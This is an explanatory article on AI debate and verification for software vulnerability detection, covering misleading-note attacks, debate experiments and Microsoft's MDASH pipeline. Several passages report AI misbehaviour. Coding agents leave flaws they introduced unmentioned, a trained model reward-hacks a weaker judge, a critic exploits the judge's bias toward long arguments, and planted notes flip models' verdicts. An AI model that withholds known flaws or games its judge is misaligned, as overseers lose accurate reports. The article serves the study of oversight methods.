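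In one example, a function displayed a log file on a web page in a way that let an attacker insert code into the page. Luna had correctly called it vulnerable, with 93% confidence. According to the note, the function never writes past the end of a certain buffer, which is true but unrelated to the flaw. Luna then called the function safe, with 98% confidence.

Hu and colleagues tried up to ten notes per function, one at a time, and counted a success if any of them changed the verdict. On average, the notes overturned 51.9% of correct verdicts from eight proprietary models and 93.1% from ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Trying ten notes and seeing the response to each gives an attacker a large advantage, since the first note alone overturned 24.1% of correct verdicts from the proprietary models and 60.4% from the open-weight ones. When Luna had to choose a single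 note without seeing any responses, it overturned 20.5% of Terra's correct verdicts and 32.0% of its own.

With ten attempts, the notes made Luna reverse its verdict on 73.5% of the vulnerable functions it had correctly flagged and 47.2% of the safe functions it had correctly cleared.

These rates partly reflect how unstable the verdicts already were. Without any note, the open-weight models averaged 54.4% accuracy, so many of their correct answers must have been guesses. Hu and colleagues also ran a comparison on 100 functions, with three attempts each. Misleading notes changed 37% of Luna's verdicts, while notes that merely restated a detail of the code changed 28%. The difference is small enough to be chance, and a model whose verdicts change when a note repeats part of the code is a poor judge of any argument.

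Checking whether each note was true would have caught few of them. When Hu and colleagues had Luna compare 407 successful notes with the code, it found only 17 that the code didn't support. In a debate, the opponent would be responsible for pointing out when a true statement is irrelevant.

Hu and colleagues tested a group discussion without an assigned opponent. The team was Luna, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers chose functions that all three had first judged correctly but on which a note had then misled Luna. All three models saw the note, gave a verdict, read one another's reasoning and answered again. The code test covered 166 such functions, selected so that the majority was right on half of them before the discussion. After the discussion, 15 correct majorities had become wrong and only three wrong ones correct, which raised the error rate from 50.0%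 to 57.2%. With a similar set of medical questions included, the error rate rose to 59.5%.

The selection of cases made recovery difficult. In every code case that started with a wrong majority, the team was unanimous, so no model began with the right answer. The correct majorities were a random sample, and many presumably included Luna, which had already been misled. The experiment also had no comparison in which the models reconsidered without reading each other's answers. The result is therefore a warning about groups that share the same misleading evidence, and doesn't show what a debater would do if its task were to attack the note.

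### Flaws that models mention only when asked

Even a model that can recognise a flaw may not report it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied this with coding agents, models that can explore and edit a whole software project. Each agent was given 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. In each task, it had to fill in missing code where the project had once had a memory flaw. Sun and colleagues then built the program and ran a known PoC to see whether the flaw had returned.

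The agents tended to copy similar code elsewhere in the project. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower than when it was secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

When the PoC triggered the flaw in an agent's work, Sun and colleagues checked whether the agent's final message had warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 had given a warning in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never had. Sun and colleagues then asked these three models, in the same conversation, whether the code contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific flaw in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the models answered in about three quarters of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

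This is some of the best evidence for giving a model the role of accuser, since a plain question got the models to report flaws they hadn't mentioned unprompted. But Sun and colleagues asked only agents whose code was vulnerable, so the rates don't show how often the same models would report flaws in secure code, VulTrial's most common mistake. And in at least 24% of the reviews, the model failed to name a flaw that the PoC had already triggered.

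## Choosing a judge and giving it something to check

When a model is asked to look for flaws, somebody still has to decide which of the flaws it reports are real. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a judge weaker than the debaters can do this well. Their tasks tested whether answers were correct, not whether code was secure. They used 976 programming contest problems, where a program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right.

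### A critic who is allowed to agree

In this format, called proposer-critic debate, one model, the proposer, answers the question. A critic then says whether the answer is right, and is free to agree with it. The two argue for two rounds, and the judge rules on the proposer's answer. In the programming tasks, the prompts described the exercise as a collaborative code review that both sides could win. The judge could read the code but not run it.

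Elasky and colleagues compared this with open consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. "Open" means that the model chooses the answer itself, whereas in some other versions of consultancy the experimenter assigns it, even if it is wrong. The main difference between the two conditions is therefore the critic.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising wrong ones. This penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. If three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 43%.

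### Gains in three pairings out of five

In each pairing, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. Qwen models come from Alibaba and gpt-oss models from OpenAI. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate vs consultancy | Share of all verdicts endorsing a wrong answer, consultancy → debate |
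| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

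The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be chance, though the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to 3 to 5 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges rejected about as many correct answers as before and endorsed fewer wrong ones, though they still endorsed many. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, so its judge endorsed roughly three fifths of the wrong programs under consultancy and a third under debate.

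Rebuttals had no measurable effect on the scores. In the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw a full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening message. For the larger Qwen pairing, stopping after that message cut the cost from about 6 cents per problem to 2. Rebuttals led the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, to change 104 verdicts from rejection to endorsement and 28 the other way, but it made about as many mistakes as before.

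### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3.5-35B had a macro-F1 of 66.1% when it judged the programs alone. Its critic's own verdicts work out at about 86%, and the judge reached 84.6% after seeing the critic's opening message. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, even though it was six times larger and could solve more of the problems itself. A model's size or programming test score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be a useful critic.

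The other condition is that the judge must verify the criticism rather than just summarise it. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of verdicts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In full debates, judges in the successful pairings had done so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges did less checking of their own when a critic was present. The share of correct verdicts that included such checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate for gpt-oss, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

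The study tested only five pairings, and the same two failed both conditions, so it can't show which condition mattered. The successful pairings also used more capable models. Nobody compared Claude's readings of the verdicts with a human's. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis and suggest testing the critic and the judge on a small set of answers with known labels before relying on debate.

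The critic also helps less when the judge is better. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge of the same programming debates, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because consultancy improved while debate scored about the same. Simplifying the smaller judge's prompt also reduced the gain, to 7.3 points. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example independently, which led the smaller judge to reject correct programs when there was no critic. The researchers consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

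If the judge is about as accurate as the critic, asking the critic directly would take less effort. The reason to have a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't train or instruct any model to mislead.

### Counterexamples the judge can trace

A counterexample shows that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails. One contest problem involved trees, which are sets of points that branch out from a single root. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points that branch out from it, directly or indirectly, plus the point itself. Given a number of points n and a target s, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if none exists. The proposer's program rejected targets below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1.

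Without a critic, the judge went through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the lower limit was wrong. The judge then tried an input that neither debater had run, with three points and a target of 3. The program built a root with two branches, giving subtree sizes of 3, 1 and 1. These add up to 5, not 3, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

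A judge can also dismiss a good counterexample. In a gpt-oss debate, the critic pointed out that a program was wrong for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The judge replied that the code had a special case for 0, which it didn't, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence. The critic also made a mistake, saying the program would print 0 when it prints 4. Running the program once on that input would have corrected both.

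These judges and critics had to trace the code, working out what each line would do without running it, and they sometimes made up the results. One critic skipped a line that updated a counter, concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated the trace after the proposer pointed out the missing step. One judge rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, on the grounds that it would write to index −1 of a Python list and so overwrite the last item. But the line before that write checks for −1 and prevents this.

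Critics objected to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest this is because a made-up rule is hard to fit to a puzzle's worked examples, while a made-up execution trace looks plausible to anyone who isn't running the code.

Even a real counterexample can mislead if the expected output is wrong. In earlier debates by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges endorsed 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The team traced this to faults in the tasks. An automated review found problems in 646 of them, most often a specification with more than one reasonable reading. One task required a series of dates including both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the expected output had nine.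 A program that followed the specification would fail this test, and a critic could truthfully say so.

### When the debaters train to win

A critic trained to persuade may behave differently from one that is only asked for its opinion. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is known as reward hacking. When the same model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct final answers directly.

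Rebuttals may matter more in training than they did for Elasky's untrained debaters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate offset this. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so they are only loosely comparable.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs the judge favoured long arguments, so the critic's messages grew until it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge. A word limit should be less of a problem for a critic that can point to a failing input, since the input is often short even when the explanation is long.

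Hammond and Adam-Day trained the judge as well as the debaters, on 4,877 programming problems. Each problem came with two programs, and GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. The faulty program still ran but failed at least one test. GPT-4o argued and GPT-4o-mini judged, without running the code. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained each model on the conversations in which it had succeeded. The judge succeeded if it gave the right verdict, and GPT-4o succeeded if it got the verdict it argued for.

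Every protocol did at least modestly better than a judge trained alone, but debate wasn't the best. The largest improvements, around 11% in accuracy, came when the judge questioned either a single model or two models that shared a goal and couldn't confer. In debates, the judge rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect this is because it's easier to argue that a program has a single flaw than that the whole program is correct. Training made the problem worse because a judge that rejects nearly everything is right mainly about faulty programs, so those were most of the examples it learned from.

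The researchers then replaced some of the judge's verdicts with the true answers during training, which greatly reduced the bias. They also counted the programs that a judge got wrong in all ten attempts. Debate did particularly well on this measure after the change, which is encouraging for security because an attacker can look for code that the judge reliably misreads. But the judge trained alone also became much more accurate, so part of the original benefit of talking to another model may have come from a poorly trained comparison judge.

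The judges in the two experiments on code had opposite biases. Elasky's judges mostly endorsed too many wrong programs, and a critic gave them reasons to reject some. Hammond and Adam-Day's judge was already suspicious, and in their debates one side always argued for rejection. A critic who is free to agree can also help a suspicious judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle answers alone, it often rejected correct ones. It accepted correct answers 33 percentage points more often after seeing the critic's opinion.

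### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on factual claims about science and technology. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on subjects most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with each copy arguing for one statement. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

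The experiments used 507 human judges in total. Among those who each read a debate and decided alone, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit of debate may be smaller than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages also imply that this group had about 92 people, and 53 correct answers out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing.

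Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did, and even after its decline Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than the human judges. The contrast is therefore less clear than the paper's title suggests. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. A judge of code often has the source and lacks only the ability to work out what it does, a situation their experiment didn't test.

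Using several judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were models. When small groups of people voted after reading a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% beforehand. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion could also move AI judges toward the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different persona, so the improvement may not come only from mixing models.

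### Fact checks that mislead

The judges in these studies could check a claim only by reasoning about it. In a small 2026 experiment, judges could look up facts, but being able to look up a few could make their verdicts worse. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 invent three continents, each with a page of history and politics, and help write 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read the page, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge couldn't see the page, but could ask another copy of Llama whether the text supported a particular statement, and this "oracle" was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

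| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge fooled | 8B judge fooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except for the test with 20 questions, which used 39. For the 70B judge, the increase from six wrong verdicts to 28 or 30 is too large to be chance. The perfect score with 20 questions is weaker evidence, because a judge fooled 5.3% of the time would still make no mistakes in 39 debates about one time in eight.

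The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right when it asked no questions but wrong when it asked some, and found two main causes. In one, which accounted for about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle answered "no". For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", and the judge took this as evidence against the honest debater.

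In about 80% of its cases, the 8B judge made a different mistake. It asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and when the oracle confirmed the statement, the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. The true but irrelevant notes that Hu and colleagues showed to models judging code worked in much the same way.

Invented worlds are only an analogy for code. The oracle was a language model interpreting a page of prose, and some of the errors came from its misreadings. Running a program doesn't depend on a model's interpretation, although someone still has to make sure the run tests the right thing. The questions also required the judge to combine several facts, so a single answer from the oracle could rarely settle a question, whereas a single failing input can refute the claim that a function is safe.

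The 8B judge's mistake could easily happen with code, though. If the defending model in the TensorFlow Lite dispute invited the judge to run the function with an index of 2, the result would be correct but just as irrelevant.

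## Requiring an executed exploit

A judge that can run code may still choose a harmless input, such as an index of 2 for a TensorFlow Lite function. Microsoft has built a system in which the accusing side has to supply the input. Its models first argue about whether an alleged flaw is real. If the allegation survives the argument, another model tries to write an input that triggers the flaw, and the system runs it.

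The system, codenamed MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness), coordinates more than 100 AI agents that use several different models. Microsoft announced it in May 2026, after its engineers used it to find 16 new flaws in Windows, including two memory errors that an attacker could reach over a network without logging in. Selected US government agencies could try it by September, according to *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

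### From allegation to crash

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes five stages:

1. Prepare: MDASH indexes the source code and studies past changes to it, to work out where an attacker could get in and what needs protecting.
2. Scan: auditor agents read the code and report possible flaws, with their evidence.
3. Validate: debater agents argue for and against each finding's reachability and exploitability.
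4. Dedupe: MDASH merges reports of the same flaw, for example when one patch would fix them all.
5. Prove: prover agents build inputs meant to trigger the flaw and run them, "where the bug class admits it".

For the TensorFlow Lite flaw, the first stage would have to show that indices can come from a model file. An auditor would report the missing check, and the debaters would argue about whether some caller already rejects negative indices. If the finding survived the debate, a prover would write a model file containing a negative index and open it in a build with AddressSanitizer, the tool Microsoft names for C and C++ code.

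Taesoo Kim, a Microsoft vice president whose team helped build MDASH, explained the debaters' roles in the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*. One agent plays the software's developer and another plays an exploit writer. Kim's team had noticed that developers often respond to a bug report by saying that the behaviour is intended because they documented it, even when the program crashes. The developer agent argues in this way, and the other agent replies that the flaw is worth fixing because of what an attacker could do with it.

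The code author in VulTrial played a similar part, but the review board's opinion was the final verdict. When agents in MDASH disagree, the majority decides, and the system marks the finding as less certain so that later stages check it more thoroughly.

The words "where the bug class admits it" are an important qualification. In Kim's example, the prover creates a PDF that crashes a PDF viewer, and anyone can repeat the test. But Kim also lists flaws that AI agents still find difficult, including side channels, where a program leaks secrets through something like its running time, and failures to follow a formal specification. Neither has to cause a crash. Kim says that when MDASH reports a bug, "there's proof associated with it", but Microsoft's written description allows for findings that no prover has triggered. For those, the debate is presumably the last check before a person reads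 the report.

### When a debater can't refute a finding

Microsoft says a finding becomes more credible if an auditor reports it and a debater fails to refute it. This follows from ordinary probability, as long as the debater refutes false findings more often than true ones.

Suppose the auditors report 100 flaws, of which 20 are real. The debater refutes 80% of the false findings and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones. That leaves 16 false findings and 18 real ones, so the chance that a surviving finding is real rises from 20% to 53%. If the debater had refuted the same share of false and real findings, the chance would still be 20%.

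A debater that misreads the code the same way the auditor does won't refute the auditor's mistakes. Microsoft therefore includes a separate leading model as an "independent counterpoint". It also uses smaller, cheaper models as debaters when there are many findings.

The benefit depends on how many false findings there are to begin with. When the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to look for flaws in the Linux kernel in 2025, it produced about one real finding for every 50 false ones, according to Willison's collection of notes, *50 posts tagged “ai-security-research”* (2026). The debater in the example would improve that to one real finding for about every 11 false ones, so over 90% of the surviving findings would still be wrong. Newer models produce far fewer false reports, but the calculation shows why it might help to run an exploit after the debate.

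Mistakenly rejecting a real finding does more harm than mistakenly approving a false one. A false finding that the debaters approve wastes some of the prover's time, but the prover never tries a finding they reject, so nothing later in the process can correct that error.

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*, published in June 2026, has some evidence on how often this happens. MDASH had attempted 1,507 tasks, each containing a known flaw, and failed on 52 of them. Microsoft traced each failure to a stage:

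| Stage | Failures | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan | 8 | No auditor identified the intended flaw |
| Validate | 10 | The debaters rejected the intended flaw as a false positive |
| Prove | 34 | No prover produced a working PoC |

In one of the ten wrong rejections, an auditor correctly suspected that the program would use memory after freeing it, but wrote only that there was a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The debaters found no way for that to happen and rejected the finding. When Microsoft repeated the scan with GPT-5.5, the new report named the line that called the clean-up function, which gave the debaters a specific path to check.

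Ten wrong rejections in about 1,500 tasks is a low rate, though the debaters may have made others that weren't counted. MDASH passed a task if it caused any crash, so it could still pass with a different flaw after the debaters rejected the intended one.

More importantly, these figures cover only one of the two rates in the calculation. Every task contained a real flaw, so debaters who approved everything would have made no wrong rejections. Measuring what the debate contributes would also require the share of false findings it removes, or the results of running MDASH without the debate, and Microsoft's posts give neither. Wang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues at least compared their systems with VulTrial on the same functions, half of which were versions with the flaw fixed.

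### Inputs that get as far as the flaw

Proving was the hardest stage in Microsoft's analysis, accounting for almost two thirds of the failures. Microsoft says it is also the main bottleneck in real projects. Many of the programs read complicated file formats, such as fonts, video and PDFs, and immediately reject a badly formed file. An input therefore has to be valid enough to be accepted and still contain whatever triggers the flaw.

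Microsoft writes that many findings in clfs.sys, the Windows driver that manages a type of log file, "look interesting until you try to construct a triggering log file". Its engineers therefore wrote a plugin for the prove stage that contains the layout of these files, the order in which Windows checks their blocks, and the states the driver goes through as it reads them. A general language model is unlikely to know these details, because the code is private. Given a suspected flaw, the plugin can build a log file that reaches the relevant code.

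The plugin makes a failed proof more informative. A prover's failure is only weak evidence against the alleged flaw if it couldn't produce a valid log file. But if it can produce valid files that reach the suspect code and nothing goes wrong, the finding starts to look doubtful.

In Microsoft's later tests, the provers sometimes worked out an input by reading the code and sometimes used fuzzing. They also modified programs to report a variable related to the flaw, then searched for inputs that pushed its value in the right direction. In one task, this let GPT-5.5-cyber, a version of the model specialised for security, trigger a flaw in an audio program without working out the full audio format. It only had to search until the reported value exceeded 128.

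Some proofs failed for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Sometimes a program took too long to build, or an input crashed the prover's copy but not the scoring copy because the two had different settings. In a dispute between two models, such a failure would make the accuser look wrong even though it had made the program crash.

### How well MDASH finds flaws

Microsoft tested MDASH on its own code and on CyberGym, a public benchmark. These are the results it announced in May:

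| Test | Known flaws | Found | False reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StorageDrive, a practice driver with planted flaws | 21 | 21 | None |
| clfs.sys, past cases | 28 | 27 (96%) | Not given |
| tcpip.sys, past cases | 7 | 7 | Not given |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 1,333 (88.45%) | Not counted |

StorageDrive is a device driver that Microsoft uses when it interviews security researchers. It has never been public, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. This is the only one of the four tests with a figure for false reports, and it was a single run on one small program. A system that found 90% of such flaws would still find all 21 about 11% of the time. The test also doesn't show which stage was responsible for the absence of false reports. The debaters or the provers may have removed many, or the auditors may not have made any.

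Microsoft ran MDASH on pre-patch versions of clfs.sys and of tcpip.sys, the Windows component that handles network traffic. It then counted how many of the flaws its security response team had confirmed over five years were found by MDASH. Seven cases are very few, since a system that found two thirds of such flaws would still find all seven about 6% of the time.

The results also call for caution because Microsoft built the specialised auditors by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may have included some of the same cases. Microsoft says the results don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find, and treats the 16 new Windows flaws as better evidence of that. But those 16 finds don't show how many flaws the system missed or how many false alarms engineers had to read.

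### What counts as success on CyberGym

*CyberGym* (2025), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs, found all of them. An AI agent receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix, and must write a PoC.

A program then runs the PoC on the software from before and after the fix. According to a summary of *CyberGym*, the PoC succeeds only if it triggers a sanitizer crash in the earlier version and no crash in the later one. The second run is a simple way to tie a crash to a particular flaw, because an input that crashes both versions may have triggered a bug that the patch didn't touch.

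This is a good test of whether a model can prove a true allegation, but not of whether it can recognise a false one. Every description is of a real flaw, so an agent that believed every allegation wouldn't score any worse. The agent also doesn't have to find the flaw unaided, though some descriptions are vague. In May, MDASH sometimes looked in the wrong part of the code, and Microsoft found that 82% of those errors came from vague descriptions that didn't name a file or function.

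Scores have risen quickly. The best systems managed about 20% when *CyberGym* appeared in 2025. In May 2026, MDASH reached 88.45%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8%, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. By August, systems from the security companies TrendAI and Sangfor were first and second, with 97.0% and 93.2%, and MDASH was fourth with 91.0%.

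In June, however, Microsoft (2026) had announced a score of 96.55% for MDASH. The CyberGym leaderboard counts only PoCs that reproduce the described flaw, while Microsoft's June figure includes any crash, which probably explains the difference. If both figures refer to the same version of MDASH, it crashed the program in some other way in more than 80 tasks. Such a crash may reveal a real flaw, but it doesn't prove the allegation the agent was given. Microsoft may also have used different measures in May and June, in which case MDASH improved by less than the eight points that the two announcements suggest.

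Small differences in score near the top of the leaderboard mean little. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmark. In some tasks the description, the patch and the expected crash don't match, so an agent can do what the description says and still fail. The leaderboard also allows several attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if one of them succeeds.

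The best single models shown on the August list, GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, scored below the leading larger systems. TrendAI says its closest competitors all use the same leading models as components, and it credits the differences to the engineering around them. Microsoft says much the same about MDASH. Both companies sell that engineering, and nobody has shown how much of the improvement comes from debate rather than from better tools or repeated attempts.

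Microsoft's follow-up experiments suggest that the models still matter. A version of MDASH with newer OpenAI models in the early stages solved 19 of the 52 failed tasks, and 23 when it also used GPT-5.5-cyber for the proofs. Microsoft attributes most of the gain to more precise findings from the auditors. The old models might also have solved some of these tasks on a second attempt, but Microsoft doesn't report that comparison.

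### How other developers check findings

Several of MDASH's developers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised this two-year contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, a system could score by submitting a "proof of vulnerability", an input that the organisers ran to see whether it triggered a sanitizer. It could also score by correctly judging reports that the organisers supplied, some of which described flaws that didn't exist. A correct judgement earned fewer points than a proof, which gave systems good reason to look for an input too.

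OSS-Fuzz, the Google service behind CyberGym's tasks, needs no separate proof stage, because every report from a fuzzer starts with an input that triggered the flaw. But it finds only flaws that its generated inputs happen to trigger, whereas a model can suspect a flaw from reading the code.

Anthropic relies on people for the final check, which it describes as the bottleneck. In six months of scanning important software, it had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, but its reviewers had examined only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In October 2026 it therefore began letting projects choose whether to wait for that check, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains. By default, maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, receive only reports that a person has reviewed. Those who sign up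 for the faster service get the model's unreviewed reports immediately and have to deal with the false positives themselves.

*Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs*, by the security company Netskope, describes a project in which every claim an OpenAI model made had to pass through a "verifier". Some verifiers were tools for tracing which functions call which. For crashes, Netskope installed the real product on a separate Windows machine and attached a debugger, which shows what a program is doing when it fails. Other tests checked whether a flaw from an old version was still present. The model could suggest many possible flaws with little effort and abandon most of them, because Netskope relied on the verifiers rather than the model's arguments.

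Some of the counts OpenAI published in November 2026 were of exploits rather than reports. With the help of its GPT-6 Cyber model, the company found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and produced 948 exploits that give a Linux user more privileges than they should have, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). A checker can confirm such an exploit by comparing the user's privileges before and after it runs. One flaw can have several exploits, so the number of exploits may differ from the number of flaws.

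An exploit that gives an attacker control is much stronger evidence than a crash. Kim calls this "a huge difference", and says that Microsoft is working on getting MDASH from causing crashes to producing such exploits. The benchmark *ExploitGym* tests this harder task on 898 cases from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with and without the standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026), whereas the best systems on CyberGym score above 90%. The two benchmarks use different cases, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, a judge who insisted on a full exploit would probably reject many real flaws that a crash would have confirmed.

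### Seven people and 99 reports

By October 2026, Kim's research group at Microsoft, the FORGE Lab, had extended its work from Windows to the Linux kernel (Kim, 2026, *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research*). In November, Microsoft and GitHub, the code-hosting company it owns, published the results of a pilot with six open-source projects, including ImageMagick, which edits images, and Netty, which handles network connections. GitHub described the pilot in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

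People did much of the work. A Microsoft model made the initial scan, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven FORGE researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix. They spent an average of about two days on each project and sent the maintainers 99 private reports, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

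The 55 fixes are useful evidence because the maintainers had no stake in Microsoft's product. A maintainer who changes the code has presumably accepted that something was wrong with it. The other 44 reports can't count as false positives because maintainers may not have dealt with them yet. The pilot also doesn't show how well an automatic system would have performed, since the researchers might have rejected many findings that MDASH's debaters would have approved.

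The maintainers seem to have valued the time it saved them. An ImageMagick maintainer told Microsoft and GitHub that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. A Netty maintainer said the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

### Projects that ask for a reproducible case

Most open-source projects don't have seven researchers to check reports for them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, but some now get hundreds at once. Many senders can't answer questions about the flaw because an AI agent found it and wrote the report, so a maintainer can't test the claim by arguing with the sender.

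Some projects have responded by requiring runnable evidence. SQLite, a widely used database program, added a file of instructions for AI agents in May 2026. The project rejects code written by agents but accepts "agentic bug reports that include a reproducible test case", as quoted by Willison. Agents may also send a patch to illustrate a possible fix, but SQLite's developers will write the actual fix themselves.

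Django, a framework for building websites, had adopted a similar rule by July 2025. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a security report must say which tools they used and verify that the report describes a "real, reproducible vulnerability". Django's security team closes reports that look like unchecked AI output without replying, and may ban people who keep sending them. Unlike SQLite's rule, Django's relies on reporters to check their own reports honestly.

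These rules began as a way to keep out bogus reports. curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for reported flaws after a surge of AI-written reports that each took hours to check, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had said in May 2025 that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI help. A year later, he was getting more than one report a day and said their quality was far higher than before. On the Linux kernel's security list, reports rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and most of the new ones were correct.

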